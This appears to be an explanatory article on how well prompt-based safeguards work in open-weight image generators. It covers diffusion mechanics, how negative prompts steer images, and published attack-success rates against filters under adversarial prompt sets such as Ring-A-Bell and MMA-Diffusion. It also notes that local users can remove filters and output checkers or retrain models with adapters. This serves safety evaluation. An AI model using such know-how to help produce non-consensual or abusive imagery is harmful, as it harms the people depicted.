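# Effectiveness of prompt-based safety filters in open-weight image generators

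## What is an open-weight image generator, and where can its prompts be controlled?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The pictures it can make depend on its weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training. Many people use image generators through a website or app whose operator keeps the weights on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight image generator publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Stable Diffusion made open-weight generators popular in 2022, and some of the successors available in late 2026 run on an ordinary gaming PC.

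Most uses of these models are harmless, such as illustration or product pictures. But people also use them to make sexual images of real, identifiable people without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Many safeguards against this act through text. A filter can block a prompt, software can alter the prompt's encoded form, and a negative prompt can name what the image should not contain. The effect of these prompt-based controls depends heavily on how the model works and who is running it.

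### From prompt to picture

Most open-weight image models in wide use are diffusion models, as Faisal notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026). Developers train them by adding random noise to a huge collection of captioned images and teaching a neural network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion does this with a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder.

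The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into lists of numbers called vectors. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The denoising network receives the user's words only as vectors.

The denoising network works on a compressed version of the image. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the early versions of Stable Diffusion used a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, about a forty-eighth of the numbers in the full image. At the start, every cell holds random values. In each denoising step, the network takes the current grid, the noise level and the encoded prompt, and predicts which part of the grid is noise. The software subtracts some of that noise and repeats the step. Cross-attention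 links every cell to every token in the prompt, so that "astronaut" can shape one region and "jungle" another. The early steps mostly set the layout, and the later steps fill in the detail. The decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels.

The number of steps varies. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the German company Black Forest Labs' announcement of a small open-weight model, gives timings for 50 steps with the base version and 16 with a distilled one. Developers train distilled models to make images in few steps, or without the second prediction per step that guidance normally needs. Guidance (short for classifier-free guidance), which negative prompts depend on, steers each step by the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt.

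A few recent models work differently. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image produces visual tokens one after another, much as a language model writes text, and a decoder converts them into an image. It has no denoising steps, so a safeguard designed to act on those steps would need reworking for this model.

### Open weights and hosted access

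On a hosted service, the user sends a prompt to the operator's server and gets back an image or a refusal, without ever handling the model. The operator can also change the prompt before generation. For example, the hosted version of FLUX 3 Image Klein expands the user's prompt, a step Black Forest Labs calls prompt upsampling. The operator can just as easily screen prompts at this stage.

Running a local copy takes little more effort. The Chinese company MiniMax hosts its H3-Image model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model's page includes a few lines of sample code that download and load the model, set a prompt, and generate an image. Once the files are on the user's machine, the user can generate images without contacting MiniMax. The company doesn't receive the prompt or the image, and it has no practical way to recall the copy.

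Hardware is not much of a barrier to running the smaller models. Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 Image Klein needs at least 8 GB of graphics memory and generates an image in under nine seconds on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card. Nvidia's model needs much more powerful hardware, and its reference set-up uses four H100 data-centre processors.

Developers often release a model's weights and also sell access to the model through their own services, as MiniMax does with H3-Image. The claim that a model "has a prompt filter" is therefore ambiguous, since the filter may belong to the service and be missing from the download. Other arrangements fall between open weights and hosted access. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes a model that the public uses through the company's servers, while business customers can license FLUX weights and run them on their own infrastructure.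 That is not an open-weight release, because the company chooses who gets the weights.

Open weights can still come with legal conditions. H3-Image's licence does not permit use in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026), but anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face.

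### From Stable Diffusion to the models of late 2026

Before August 2022, the best-known text-to-image models, DALL-E and Midjourney, were available only as cloud services. On 22 August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which it had developed with the company Runway and the CompVis research group at LMU Munich, and published its code and weights. Training the model cost about $600,000 in computing, but running it cost next to nothing, and an optimised version needed only 2.4 GB of graphics memory. Hobbyists soon built their own interfaces for it and trained their own variants.

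The developers trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 (November 2022) from scratch on a filtered set of images, an early attempt to keep unwanted content out of the weights. Stable Diffusion XL followed in July 2023 with 3.5 billion parameters, and a distilled version, XL Turbo, came out that November. Stable Diffusion 3, previewed in February 2024, replaced the original denoising network, called a U-Net, with a transformer, the architecture behind language models.

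By then, part of the original team had left. Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024 with a model called FLUX.1. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) traces the experience of the company's staff to Stable Diffusion and to latent diffusion, the method behind it.

In September 2026, Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1, which combines image generation and editing in one model (TechNode, *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing*, 2026). It has 7 billion parameters, and Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that it produces an image in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a home graphics card from 2020. Alibaba released it under stricter terms than the previous Qwen-Image, dropping the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Developpez.com, *Alibaba Cloud lance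 Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images*).

FLUX 3 Image Klein came out on 15 October with 5.6 billion parameters, not counting its text encoder. In its developer's own evaluations, it beat Qwen-Image-2.1 and the larger Krea 2, another open-weight model. MiniMax's H3-Image followed in November. MiniMax says it makes a 4096 by 4096 pixel image in under ten seconds, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first among open-weight models for both generation and editing on 12 November, according to 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Nvidia published the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image on 25 November, for non-commercial research and evaluation only.

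### One prompt, five places for a safeguard

Take the prompt "an astronaut in a jungle" and follow it through a diffusion model.

The text may first go through a prompt filter, a separate program that blocks or changes prompts before the model generates anything. The filter should let the astronaut prompt through. The text encoder then turns the words into vectors. At this stage a safeguard can edit the encoded prompt, for instance by weakening whatever in the vectors corresponds to nudity. Ideally this leaves the astronaut unchanged, but such edits can alter harmless pictures too, so testers measure image quality as well as safety.

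The negative prompt acts in the next stage, when the model starts from noise and removes it in steps. A user who wants to see the astronaut's face might enter "helmet" as the negative prompt. A service can also enter a fixed list of unwanted subjects there without its users knowing.

The model uses its weights in every one of those steps. A safeguard in the weights makes the model unable, or less able, to draw something. Developers can filter the images before training, or they can change the finished weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept, which is called concept erasure. Finally, the decoder produces the pixels, and an output checker, another separate program, can inspect the picture and withhold it. Because the checker judges the image itself, it may catch a bad picture even when the prompt looks innocent.

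| Place | Who controls it on a hosted service | Who controls it in a local copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | The operator | The user, who may run none |
| Encoded prompt | The operator | The user |
| Negative prompt | The operator, though some services let users add their own | The user |
| Weights | The operator, who picks and maintains the model | The developer until release, then the user |
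| Output checker | The operator | The user, who may run none |

The right-hand column shows the main difficulty with open weights. A developer can include a filter and a checker in the download, but both run as ordinary software on the user's machine, and the user can remove them. A safeguard in the weights is harder to remove because it isn't a separate program, so someone has to retrain the model at least a little.

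The newer models also accept reference images, which a filter that reads only text cannot inspect. This gap exists on hosted services too. FLUX 3 Image Klein accepts up to ten reference images per request and H3-Image up to sixteen. When somebody uploads a photograph of a real person and asks for an edit, much of the request is in the photograph.

### Four kinds of user

How much a safeguard achieves depends on who is on the other side of it, and four kinds of user are worth keeping apart.

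The default user types ordinary prompts and doesn't change any settings. This user can still get unsafe images, because models trained on pictures scraped from the web sometimes add nudity or gore that the user didn't request. A modest safeguard may be enough for this user.

Some users try to get a forbidden image from a hosted service by rewording the prompt until a version gets through. They can only submit prompts and see which ones the service refuses. The operator can watch for repeated attempts, close the account or update the filter overnight.

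A local user runs a downloaded copy of the model and controls everything in the right-hand column of the table. No operator blocks the user's prompts, and nobody logs them.

A user who retrains a model changes its weights, usually with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that teaches the model a new subject or style. The most common kind is called LoRA. Black Forest Labs advertised support for LoRA training from the day it released FLUX 3 Image Klein, because customers want models that can depict their products. The same technique can teach a model the face of a private person, or a kind of content that the developer left out. Once one person has trained an adapter and put it online, any local user can add it to a copy of the model it was made for.

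A test that simulates the default user tells us little about the other three.

### How researchers score safety

The usual measure of a safety filter is the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts that still produce an image judged unsafe. If testers run 1,000 prompts through a protected model and 150 of the images are judged unsafe, the rate is 15 percent.

The figure depends partly on which prompts are tested and on the number of tries. Blunt requests are easier to stop than prompts written to slip past a filter. Each new random start gives a different picture, and a determined user will try more than once. If the tries were independent, a safeguard that fails 15 percent of the time on a single try would fail at least once in ten tries about 80 percent of the time.

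Researchers mostly use automatic classifiers to identify unsafe images, which spares people from looking through tens of thousands of disturbing pictures. Two common ones are NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and Q16, which flags a wider range of inappropriate content. Both make mistakes, and these distort the results most when a safeguard works well. Suppose a classifier misses a fifth of unsafe images and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If 10 percent of a model's images are unsafe, the classifier would flag 12.5 percent, which is tolerable. If only 1 percent are unsafe, it would flag almost 6 percent, and most of those would be safe images. Small measured differences between two good safeguards may therefore mean very little.

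A system can also get a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so a fair test also counts false blocks, meaning harmless prompts that a filter stops or harmless images that a checker withholds. When unsafe prompts are rare, false blocks can far outnumber correct ones. If one prompt in a thousand is unsafe, a filter that stops 95 percent of unsafe prompts and 2 percent of harmless ones will block about 21 harmless prompts for every unsafe one it blocks.

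Safeguards can also degrade the images they allow, and two measures are standard for checking this. The CLIP score uses the CLIP model to rate how closely an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Neither measures safety, and neither do the figures that developers advertise. For example, MiniMax announced H3-Image with charts of speed and price but no attack success rate.

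## How does a negative prompt steer the image?

A negative prompt acts through guidance, which compares the network's noise predictions with and without the user's prompt. For the prediction without it, the software normally gives the network an empty prompt. When a user enters "umbrella" as a negative prompt, the software replaces the empty prompt with "umbrella". The network handles the word as it would in an ordinary prompt and predicts the noise as if the picture showed an umbrella. The software then steers the image away from umbrellas by subtracting this prediction from the one made with the user's prompt.

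This makes negative prompts easy to add, with little extra compute. It also explains much of their odd behaviour, including cases where a negative prompt adds an object to the picture.

### From guidance to the negative prompt

Without guidance, a diffusion model often follows its prompt only loosely. An early remedy, classifier guidance, used a separate image classifier to push each denoising step towards a chosen category. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) notes that this method requires an extra model and that a classifier with a limited number of categories can't represent a complicated description.

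Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, did away with the classifier. In their method, developers train the network on captioned images but occasionally replace the caption with an empty one. The same network learns to predict noise both with a description and without one, and the software combines the two predictions at every step:

guided prediction = e(empty) + s × [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

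Here e(prompt) is the network's prediction when it receives the prompt, e(empty) is its prediction when it receives an empty text, and s is the guidance scale. The bracket is what the prompt adds, and s multiplies it. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that when s is above 1, the software moves away from the unprompted prediction. The images then match their prompts better but vary less.

A negative prompt takes the place of the empty text:

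guided prediction = e(negative) + s × [e(positive) − e(negative)]

Collecting the terms gives s × e(positive) − (s − 1) × e(negative). At s = 7.5, a common setting for early versions of Stable Diffusion, the software adds 7.5 times the positive prediction and subtracts 6.5 times the negative one. Because the scale s sets both weights, a user who raises it to make the model follow the positive prompt more closely also pushes the image harder away from the negative prompt.

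Guidance already needs two predictions per step, so a negative prompt adds almost no computing time. A distilled model that makes only one prediction per step has no second prediction to subtract. The formula also works with networks that don't predict noise. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) uses it with Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the grid should move on its way from noise to image.

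### A beach without an umbrella

A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the first number measures how far a prediction moves the image towards a beach, and the second how far it moves the image towards an umbrella. (Predictions of noise have the opposite sign, because the software subtracts them, but the sums work the same way.)

The user's prompt is "a sunny day at the beach". Beach photographs often include umbrellas, so the prompt's prediction contains some umbrella even though the user didn't mention one:

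- e(positive) = (1.0, 0.6)
- e(empty) = (0.1, 0.2)
- e(negative), for the word "umbrella" = (0.2, 0.9)

With s = 7.5 and no negative prompt, the beach part is 0.1 + 7.5 × 0.9 = 6.85 and the umbrella part is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2. Guidance has strengthened the umbrella along with the beach.

With the negative prompt, the beach part is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.8 = 6.2 and the umbrella part is 0.9 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −1.35. The step now moves the image away from umbrellas. It also moves the image slightly less towards a beach, because the network's prediction for "umbrella" includes a small beach part. A negative prompt can similarly weaken anything that often appears with the unwanted object in the training pictures.

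If the image was never going to contain an umbrella, the umbrella part of e(positive) is 0, and the sum becomes 0.9 + 7.5 × (−0.9) = −5.85. The step then moves away from umbrellas more than four times as strongly as before, even though there was no umbrella to remove.

Ordinary guidance with an empty prompt accounts for −1.3 of that, and the negative prompt contributes the other −4.55. In the earlier case, it took the umbrella part from 3.2 to −1.35, also a change of −4.55. If the empty-prompt and negative-prompt predictions stay fixed, the negative prompt changes the result by the same amount whether or not the prompt's own prediction contains an umbrella. In a real model, e(negative) changes from step to step because the network computes it from the current grid, but the multiplier of 6.5 stays the same.

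### Other formulas for negation

Research papers on negative guidance don't all use this formula. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, proposed a different one in June 2022, two months before the release of Stable Diffusion. They wanted to assemble images from several concepts with the logical operators AND and NOT. Their NOT uses all three predictions:

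e(empty) + w × [e(positive) − e(negative)]

Liu and colleagues warned that negation on its own can be ill-defined. An image that is "not dark" might be bright, but it might also be random noise. Their negation operator therefore always pairs the unwanted concept with a wanted one, which keeps the result looking like a real image.

Another group of methods subtracts a separate negative term, with its own strength L:

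e(positive) − L × [e(negative) − e(empty)]

The beach example gives a different result under each rule:

| Rule | Beach | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance, s = 7.5, no negative prompt | 6.85 | 3.2 |
| Negative prompt in place of the empty prompt, s = 7.5 | 6.2 | −1.35 |
| The NOT operator of Liu and colleagues, w = 7.5 | 6.1 | −2.05 |
| Separate negative term, L = 6.5 | 0.35 | −3.95 |

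The rule in the last row differs most because it doesn't amplify the positive prompt. Applying ordinary guidance with scale s and then subtracting a separate term with L = s − 1 gives the same result as putting the negative prompt in place of the empty one. Any other combination of s and L gives a different image. When a paper compares a new safeguard with "negative prompting", it is worth checking which formula the paper used, since most users' software runs the one in the table's second row.

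### How negative prompts came into use

Sources disagree about where the everyday version of the negative prompt came from. Golan and colleagues trace it to the 2022 paper on Google's Imagen model, while Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, cite a blog post about Stable Diffusion 2.0. Hobbyists' interfaces for Stable Diffusion brought it to ordinary users. It required only a small change to the program. According to one interface's documentation page, *negative prompt*, the code encodes the negative prompt and passes it to the sampler in place of the unconditional text. In the page's example, the prompt describes a castle in a forest, and the negative prompts are unwanted features such as graininess, fog and the colour purple.

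Early users mostly wrote negative prompts to get better pictures, not safer ones. After the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0, many users complained that their old prompts gave worse results. Some found that negative prompts such as "ugly" and "bad anatomy" made images sharper and more detailed. Hobbyists also trained tokens on pictures made from typical negative prompts, so that a single token could replace a long list of faults.

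These early trials showed that an image may follow its negative prompt only loosely. Given a prompt for a cyberpunk forest and the negative prompt "trees, green", Stable Diffusion 2.0 still drew a forest, though a more abstract one. In another image, a general-purpose negative prompt meant to improve quality removed the human teeth specified in the main prompt.

*Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* (2024) argues that people and diffusion models associate words with images differently, so a negative prompt that works well for the model can look strange to a person. The paper's method has the model generate an image that fits the prompt as badly as possible, then turns that image into a negative prompt. A service that uses a fixed negative prompt as a safeguard will naturally list unwanted subjects in words that make sense to people, and those may not be the words that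 move the model furthest from the content.

### When a negative prompt takes hold

Ban and colleagues studied when a negative prompt takes effect. They ran Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 denoising steps and recorded its cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word is linked to each part of the emerging image. Earlier work had averaged these maps across all steps, but Ban and colleagues kept each step's maps separate to see when a word first became strongly linked to the right part of the image.

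Attention maps for words in the negative prompt took longer to settle on the matching part of the image. The map for "glasses" centred on a woman's head within the first four steps when the word was in the positive prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. Adjectives behaved similarly. The map for "rusty" in a negative prompt settled on a coin only after the coin had appeared.

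The guidance formula explains the delay. At each step, the network makes its positive and negative predictions separately from the same noisy grid, and the two are combined only by subtraction. The network therefore cannot use the word "woman" from the positive prompt when it predicts where "glasses" would go. It can predict their position only once a face is visible in the grid.

To measure the delay, Ban and colleagues compared the attention strength of a word in the negative prompt with that of the most closely related word in the positive prompt, such as "glasses" with "woman". They used ten prompt pairs, each with ten random starts. For nouns, the ratio began near 1, peaked at about step 5, and fell as the object disappeared. For adjectives, it began lower and levelled off at about step 10.

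Timing also separated successes from failures. In a successful attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative prompt's attention reached the plant's location between steps 4 and 7. In a failed attempt, it arrived only at step 8, when the plant was almost fully formed, and the negative prompt changed little beyond fine details. Ban and colleagues conclude that removal works by cancellation. The positive prediction contains a pattern that would become a plant, the negative prediction contains a similar pattern in the same place, and the subtraction removes the plant only if the two patterns line up in time.

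### Objects that a negative prompt creates

Ban and colleagues also found an effect they call reverse activation. They took prompts that didn't normally produce a certain object and named that object in a negative prompt during only the first few steps. The object then appeared in the finished picture. For example, using "glasses" as a negative prompt in the first three steps produced a person wearing glasses.

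A negative prompt can produce the object it is meant to exclude. Where the model might draw a tower in a plain sky, subtracting a tower-shaped pattern from the uniform background leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as adding the pattern would. The training pictures include many empty skies and many finished towers but few faint outlines of towers, so once an outline appears, the network's next predictions tend to complete it.

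Ban and colleagues call this the inducing effect. They tested five prompt pairs with ten random starts each, and found that the positive prediction pointed further towards the unwanted object with the negative prompt than without it.

The subtraction cancels this pull while the negative prompt is on. If the software drops the negative prompt after a few steps, the pull remains because the network's predictions change slowly. Predictions at neighbouring steps were up to 99.5 percent similar during the first 25 steps. Ban and colleagues call this the momentum effect, and it carries the half-formed object into the finished image.

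Ordinary software keeps the negative prompt on throughout generation, so users won't usually see reverse activation. The published examples are individual pictures, so they don't establish how often it happens. Still, they show that a little negative guidance can be counterproductive as a safeguard.

### How often the object disappears

If negative prompts disturb the picture when they start early and fail when they start late, the best starting point should be in between. Ban and colleagues tested this by starting the negative prompt at different steps and counting how many steps it needed to remove the object. In one example, it needed about ten steps when it started at the first step and about four when it started at the sixth. Starting at step 11 or later did not work, because the object's shape was already settled.

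Stable Diffusion Art's tutorial *How to use negative prompts?* recommends a similar trick. In its example, the user wants hair to cover the ears in a portrait. Applying a strong negative prompt for "ear" from the beginning changes the whole composition. Starting it at a later step still covers the ears but keeps the portrait close to the original.

Ban and colleagues then ran a larger test, with the negative prompt active only in steps 5 to 15. They took 1,000 captions from each of six public collections and used each caption with five random starts. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, listed the objects in the resulting pictures. The researchers regenerated the pictures with a negative prompt against one of those objects, and GPT-4V judged whether the object was gone. People also judged results.

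| Judge | Negative prompt at every step | Negative prompt in steps 5 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63% removed | 54% removed |
| People | 80% removed | 65% removed |

The columns here are reversed from the preprint's caption, which gives the lower figures to the ordinary negative prompt, because the preprint's own ratios contradict that caption. Ban and colleagues define the relative removal rate as their method's rate divided by the ordinary one, and they report 85 percent for GPT-4V's judgements. That is close to 54 divided by 63 (86 percent), whereas 63 divided by 54 is 117 percent. Their text also says that the shorter treatment loses some removals that the ordinary one achieves.

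The shorter treatment disturbs the rest of the picture less. GPT-4V rated its images closer to the original in 83 percent of comparisons, and people agreed in 88 percent. That may be worth a few more failures to somebody retouching a portrait, but the removal rate matters more for a safeguard, and the ordinary negative prompt has the higher rate.

Even so, the ordinary negative prompt left the object in the picture between a fifth and more than a third of the time, depending on who judged. These were everyday objects, and some captions probably named the object the negative prompt was meant to remove, which makes the task harder. Removal also varied with the type of picture, from 57 percent in one caption collection to 71 percent in another by GPT-4V's count. The human and automatic scores for the same treatment differed by 17 points, more than the 9-point difference GPT-4V found between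 the two treatments. A safeguard that works this way therefore starts from a modest success rate on harmless objects, and tests with unsafe content raise further problems.

### Why a fixed push is wrong in theory

In the beach example, the negative prompt pushed just as hard when the image contained nothing to remove. A short derivation gives the push it should apply instead.

Leave the positive prompt aside for a moment and suppose that the only aim is an image without an umbrella. Early on, the noisy grid could still turn into many different pictures. Given an empty prompt, an ideal network predicts the average over all of them, with likelier pictures counting for more. Some of these pictures contain an umbrella and the rest don't. Let p be the probability that the picture contains one, judging from the current grid. The average then splits in two:

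e(empty) = p × e(umbrella) + (1 − p) × e(no umbrella)

The software can get the first two predictions from the network, and it needs the last one. Solving for it gives:

e(no umbrella) = e(empty) − [p / (1 − p)] × [e(umbrella) − e(empty)]

This looks like the rule with a separate negative term, except that the strength L is no longer a fixed number. It is p / (1 − p), the odds that the picture contains an umbrella:

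| Probability that the picture contains the object | Correct strength |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The software should barely steer the image away from an umbrella when one is very unlikely to appear, but should steer nearly ten thousand times more strongly when one is almost certain, so no fixed setting comes close to suiting both cases.

A one-dimensional example shows the damage. Suppose every image is a single number, with equal numbers of wanted images clustered around −3 and unwanted ones around +3. Each cluster is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1, so the pull towards its centre equals the distance from it. The next table shows how hard the negative term pushes at three positions. A minus sign means a push towards the wanted side.

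| Position | Chance of belonging to the unwanted cluster | Push with a fixed strength of 1 | Correct push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, centre of the wanted cluster | almost 0 | −6 | almost 0 |
| 0, halfway between | 0.5 | −3 | −3 |
| +3, centre of the unwanted cluster | almost 1 | almost 0 | −6 |

The fixed push has the right strength halfway between the clusters, but it is too weak at the unwanted cluster and too strong at the other. At +3, the predictions for the unwanted concept and for an empty prompt are practically identical, because the network already predicts an unwanted image without a prompt. Multiplying their difference by a fixed number therefore has almost no effect. At −3, the two predictions differ greatly, so the push is strongest on an image that was already fine. An image there would drift to −9, far from anything in the training data, before the pull of its own cluster balanced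 the push.

A real generator begins with so much noise that the clusters overlap, so a fixed push can still steer many images to the right side early on. The push becomes less effective as the noise clears. This fits Ban and colleagues' failed attempts, in which the negative prompt did little once the plant had formed.

The same mistake appears in the probabilities behind Liu and colleagues' NOT operator. Their formula divides each image's probability by the chance that the image shows the unwanted concept, whereas exact exclusion would multiply it by the chance that the image does not. If two images are both almost certainly free of umbrellas, with chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 of showing one, division favours the second a hundredfold, although exact exclusion would treat them nearly alike. If the chances are instead 99 percent and 50 percent, exact exclusion would favour the second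 image fiftyfold, but division favours it only twofold.

Dynamic negative guidance, a 2025 method that needs no extra training, replaces the fixed strength with an estimate of the correct one. It starts from an assumed probability that the image will contain the unwanted concept. After each denoising step, the software checks whether the prediction for the unwanted concept or the one for an empty prompt better accounts for how the grid has just changed. It then raises or lowers the probability, which strengthens or weakens the push away from the concept.

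The probability estimate has to be accurate, though, because a small error near certainty changes the required strength a lot. A probability of 0.98 requires a strength of 49, while 0.99 requires 99. If the starting estimate is far too low, the push may arrive after the object has formed. The correct push also depends on the user's own prompt. To remove umbrellas from beach pictures exactly, the software would need the network's prediction for a beach with an umbrella, but the usual negative prompt supplies a prediction for umbrellas in general, which may be quite different.

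Golan and colleagues found practical evidence that a negative prompt works better when it adapts to the emerging image, though their goal was novelty. They asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 for new types of pets, plants, clothes and vehicles, and used negative prompts to steer it away from familiar ones. At each step, a second model identified the subject of the unfinished picture, and the software added that name to the negative prompt. In the version with the highest novelty score, GPT-4o could not assign 40 percent of the finished images to any familiar type, compared with 9 to 11 percent for fixed lists of 10 to 28 familiar types. The figure was 6.5 percent when Golan and colleagues took a list that had worked for one random start and used it from the beginning with another. A service that relies on a fixed list of forbidden subjects uses this weaker method, because it applies the same words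 to every picture at every step.

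## How well do negative prompts keep unsafe content out?

With ordinary prompts, a negative prompt against unsafe content roughly halves the share of images that a classifier flags. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts designed to get around safeguards, a negative prompt naming nudity let through between a fifth and almost half of the unsafe images, and one naming violence let through far more. Newer methods adjust how they steer away from unsafe content as the image forms, and they do much better on the same prompts.

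### Safe Latent Diffusion and the I2P prompts

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, wanted to know how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces inappropriate images in normal use. They searched Lexica, an archive of Stable Diffusion users' images and prompts, for 26 terms covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity, and collected the prompts behind up to 250 images per term. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts, which they published as I2P (inappropriate image prompts).

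Most of these prompts look harmless. A toxic-language detector flagged only 1.5 percent of them, yet classifiers flagged 39 percent of the resulting images. In another experiment, short, non-sexual prompts that each named one of 50 countries produced nude images 35 percent of the time on average, and more than 75 percent of the time for Japan. The model learned this association from its training images. A filter based on bad words would miss nearly all such cases.

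Safe Latent Diffusion, the safeguard that Schramowski and colleagues proposed, makes three predictions at each denoising step: one for the user's prompt, one for an empty prompt, and one for a fixed list of 20 unwanted subjects. For each number in the grid, the software subtracts the prediction for the unwanted subjects from the prediction for the user's prompt, and steers the image away from those subjects only where the result falls below a threshold. An ordinary negative prompt acts on the whole grid, so Safe Latent Diffusion should change unrelated parts of the picture less.

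Two more settings control the timing. A warm-up period leaves the first steps alone so that the layout can form. Momentum carries part of each push over to later steps, so repeated pushes in the same direction build up. The method comes in four presets, from Weak to Max. Max has no warm-up and a threshold so high that it pushes almost everywhere, which makes it very similar to a negative prompt. At a guidance scale of 7.5, its full push, before momentum, is 7.5 times the difference between the unwanted and empty predictions, compared with 6.5 times for a negative prompt.

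Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The table gives the percentage of flagged images.

| Subject of the prompts | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 35 | 12 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| Violence | 43 | 24 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Shocking images | 52 | 28 | 41 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
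| All seven subjects | 39 | 18 | 29 | 19 | 13 | 9 |

The plain negative prompt did about as well as the Medium preset. It may have done better than the table suggests, because Q16 flags many acceptable pictures. Schramowski and colleagues estimate its false-positive rate at roughly 9 percent, the rate measured for the Max preset. If that is right, and the classifiers missed no unsafe pictures, the true share of unsafe pictures would be about 33 percent without a safeguard and 10 percent with a negative prompt. The negative prompt would then have reduced unsafe pictures by about 70 percent.

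Image quality fell slightly. FID, measured against real photographs, rose from 14.4 to 18.8 with the Max preset, but people rated the safeguarded image at least as good as the original in about 63 percent of cases. The method also helped with Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of its training data. Classifiers still flagged 29 percent of the images that model generated from the sexual prompts without a safeguard, compared with 5 percent with Max.

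### Prompts designed to defeat safeguards

The people who wrote the I2P prompts weren't trying to defeat a safeguard. Researchers have since used automatic search to find adversarial prompts, which make a model produce unsafe images despite its protections. In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a dozen safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four collections of these prompts. Their negative prompt contained seven terms for nudity and sexual acts, and they used NudeNet to judge the images.

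Five of the safeguards (ESD, CA, MACE, UCE and RECE) are concept-erasure methods. SAFREE removes unsafe components from the encoded prompt. Safe text embedding guidance (STG) adjusts the encoded prompt using a classifier's output for the unfinished image. TraSCE steers the denoising steps with extra gradient calculations. Choi and colleagues also tested dynamic negative guidance and their own method, Concept Removal Guidance.

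The next table gives attack success rates in percent. It also gives FID, which has an unusual meaning here. Choi and colleagues compared images of harmless scenes made with a safeguard to those made by the unprotected model, so FID measures how much the safeguard alters images that needed no correction.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
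| None | 92.6 | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | – |
| Fixed negative prompt | 21.1 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 95.6 | 90.7 | 68.3 | 94.5 | 57.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 92.6 | 91.4 | 58.5 | 91.3 | 58.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 78.9 | 78.8 | 50.7 | 88.5 | 62.6 |
| SAFREE | 50.5 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 61.1 | 55.8 |
| STG | 32.6 | 33.1 | 31.7 | 58.4 | 65.4 |
| TraSCE | 16.8 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 57.1 |
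| Dynamic negative guidance | 22.1 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| ESD (erasure) | 2.1 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 53.4 |
| CA (erasure) | 60.0 | 63.6 | 41.5 | 56.8 | 56.2 |
| MACE (erasure) | 13.7 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 67.5 |
| UCE (erasure) | 15.8 | 29.8 | 12.0 | 36.4 | 63.3 |
| RECE (erasure) | 8.4 | 37.7 | 15.5 | 69.5 | 58.4 |

The fixed negative prompt beat several more elaborate methods, including SAFREE and the erasure method CA, on all four collections. MACE was safer on all four but altered harmless images more. Adding a negative prompt to a model that has undergone concept erasure may not combine the benefits of both, because guidance can lose its effect on such a model (*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025).

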